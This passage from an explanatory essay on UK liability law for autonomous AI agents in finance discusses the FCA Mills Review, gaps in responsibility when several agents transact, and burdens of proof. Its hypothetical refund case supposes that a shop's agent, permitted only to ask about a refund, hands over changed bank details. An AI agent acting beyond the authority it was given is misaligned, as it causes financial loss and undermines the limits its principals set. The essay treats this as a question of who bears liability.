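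That reminder makes clear whom the regulator will pursue, but not how companies should share a loss. A bank could discipline the right manager and still spend years arguing with its software vendor over who pays.

### Whether existing law is enough

The case for existing law is that it already places responsibility on the company that chose the agent, set its permissions and benefits from its work. The shop can recover its £12,000 without any law on AI, and Moffatt won with an ordinary negligence claim. If AI systems were treated as legal persons, a company could try to shift its debts to a system with no money. The FCA's Mills Review also finds the UK's regulatory framework sound overall. Many of the people it consulted worked in the industry and did not ask for a new regime. They would bear the cost of new rules, but they would also benefit from clearer ones.

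The argument that existing frameworks leave gaps in responsibility is strongest when several companies' agents deal with one another. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026) finds that these frameworks do not make responsibility clear enough for payments that involve several agents and outside companies. It recommends legal rules and dispute procedures that "unambiguously assign accountability" when autonomous agents transact.

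Suppose the shop had its own agent, which gave the manufacturer's agent the wrong account number. The manufacturer could argue that it paid the account the shop gave it. The shop might reply that its agent had permission to ask about the refund but not to change its bank details. The FCA's Mills Review notes that the UK has no register of companies operating AI agents and no standard way for a consumer to give an agent limited authority over a wide range of financial actions. It also argues that a financial company that cannot tell who will bear such a loss will probably ask a person to confirm each step. Unclear liability can therefore keep agents at the approval stage even when they are reliable enough to act alone.

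Carelessness is also hard for an outsider to prove, because only the company, the vendor or the developer holds the necessary test results and logs. In 2022, the European Commission proposed a directive that would have made it easier to obtain such evidence and prove fault, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. Stricter liability would remove the need to prove carelessness, though lawmakers would still have to decide who pays. In the refund case, the manufacturer could have set a lower payment limit, the vendor could have built a tool that paid only accounts on file, and the developer could have trained a more accurate model.
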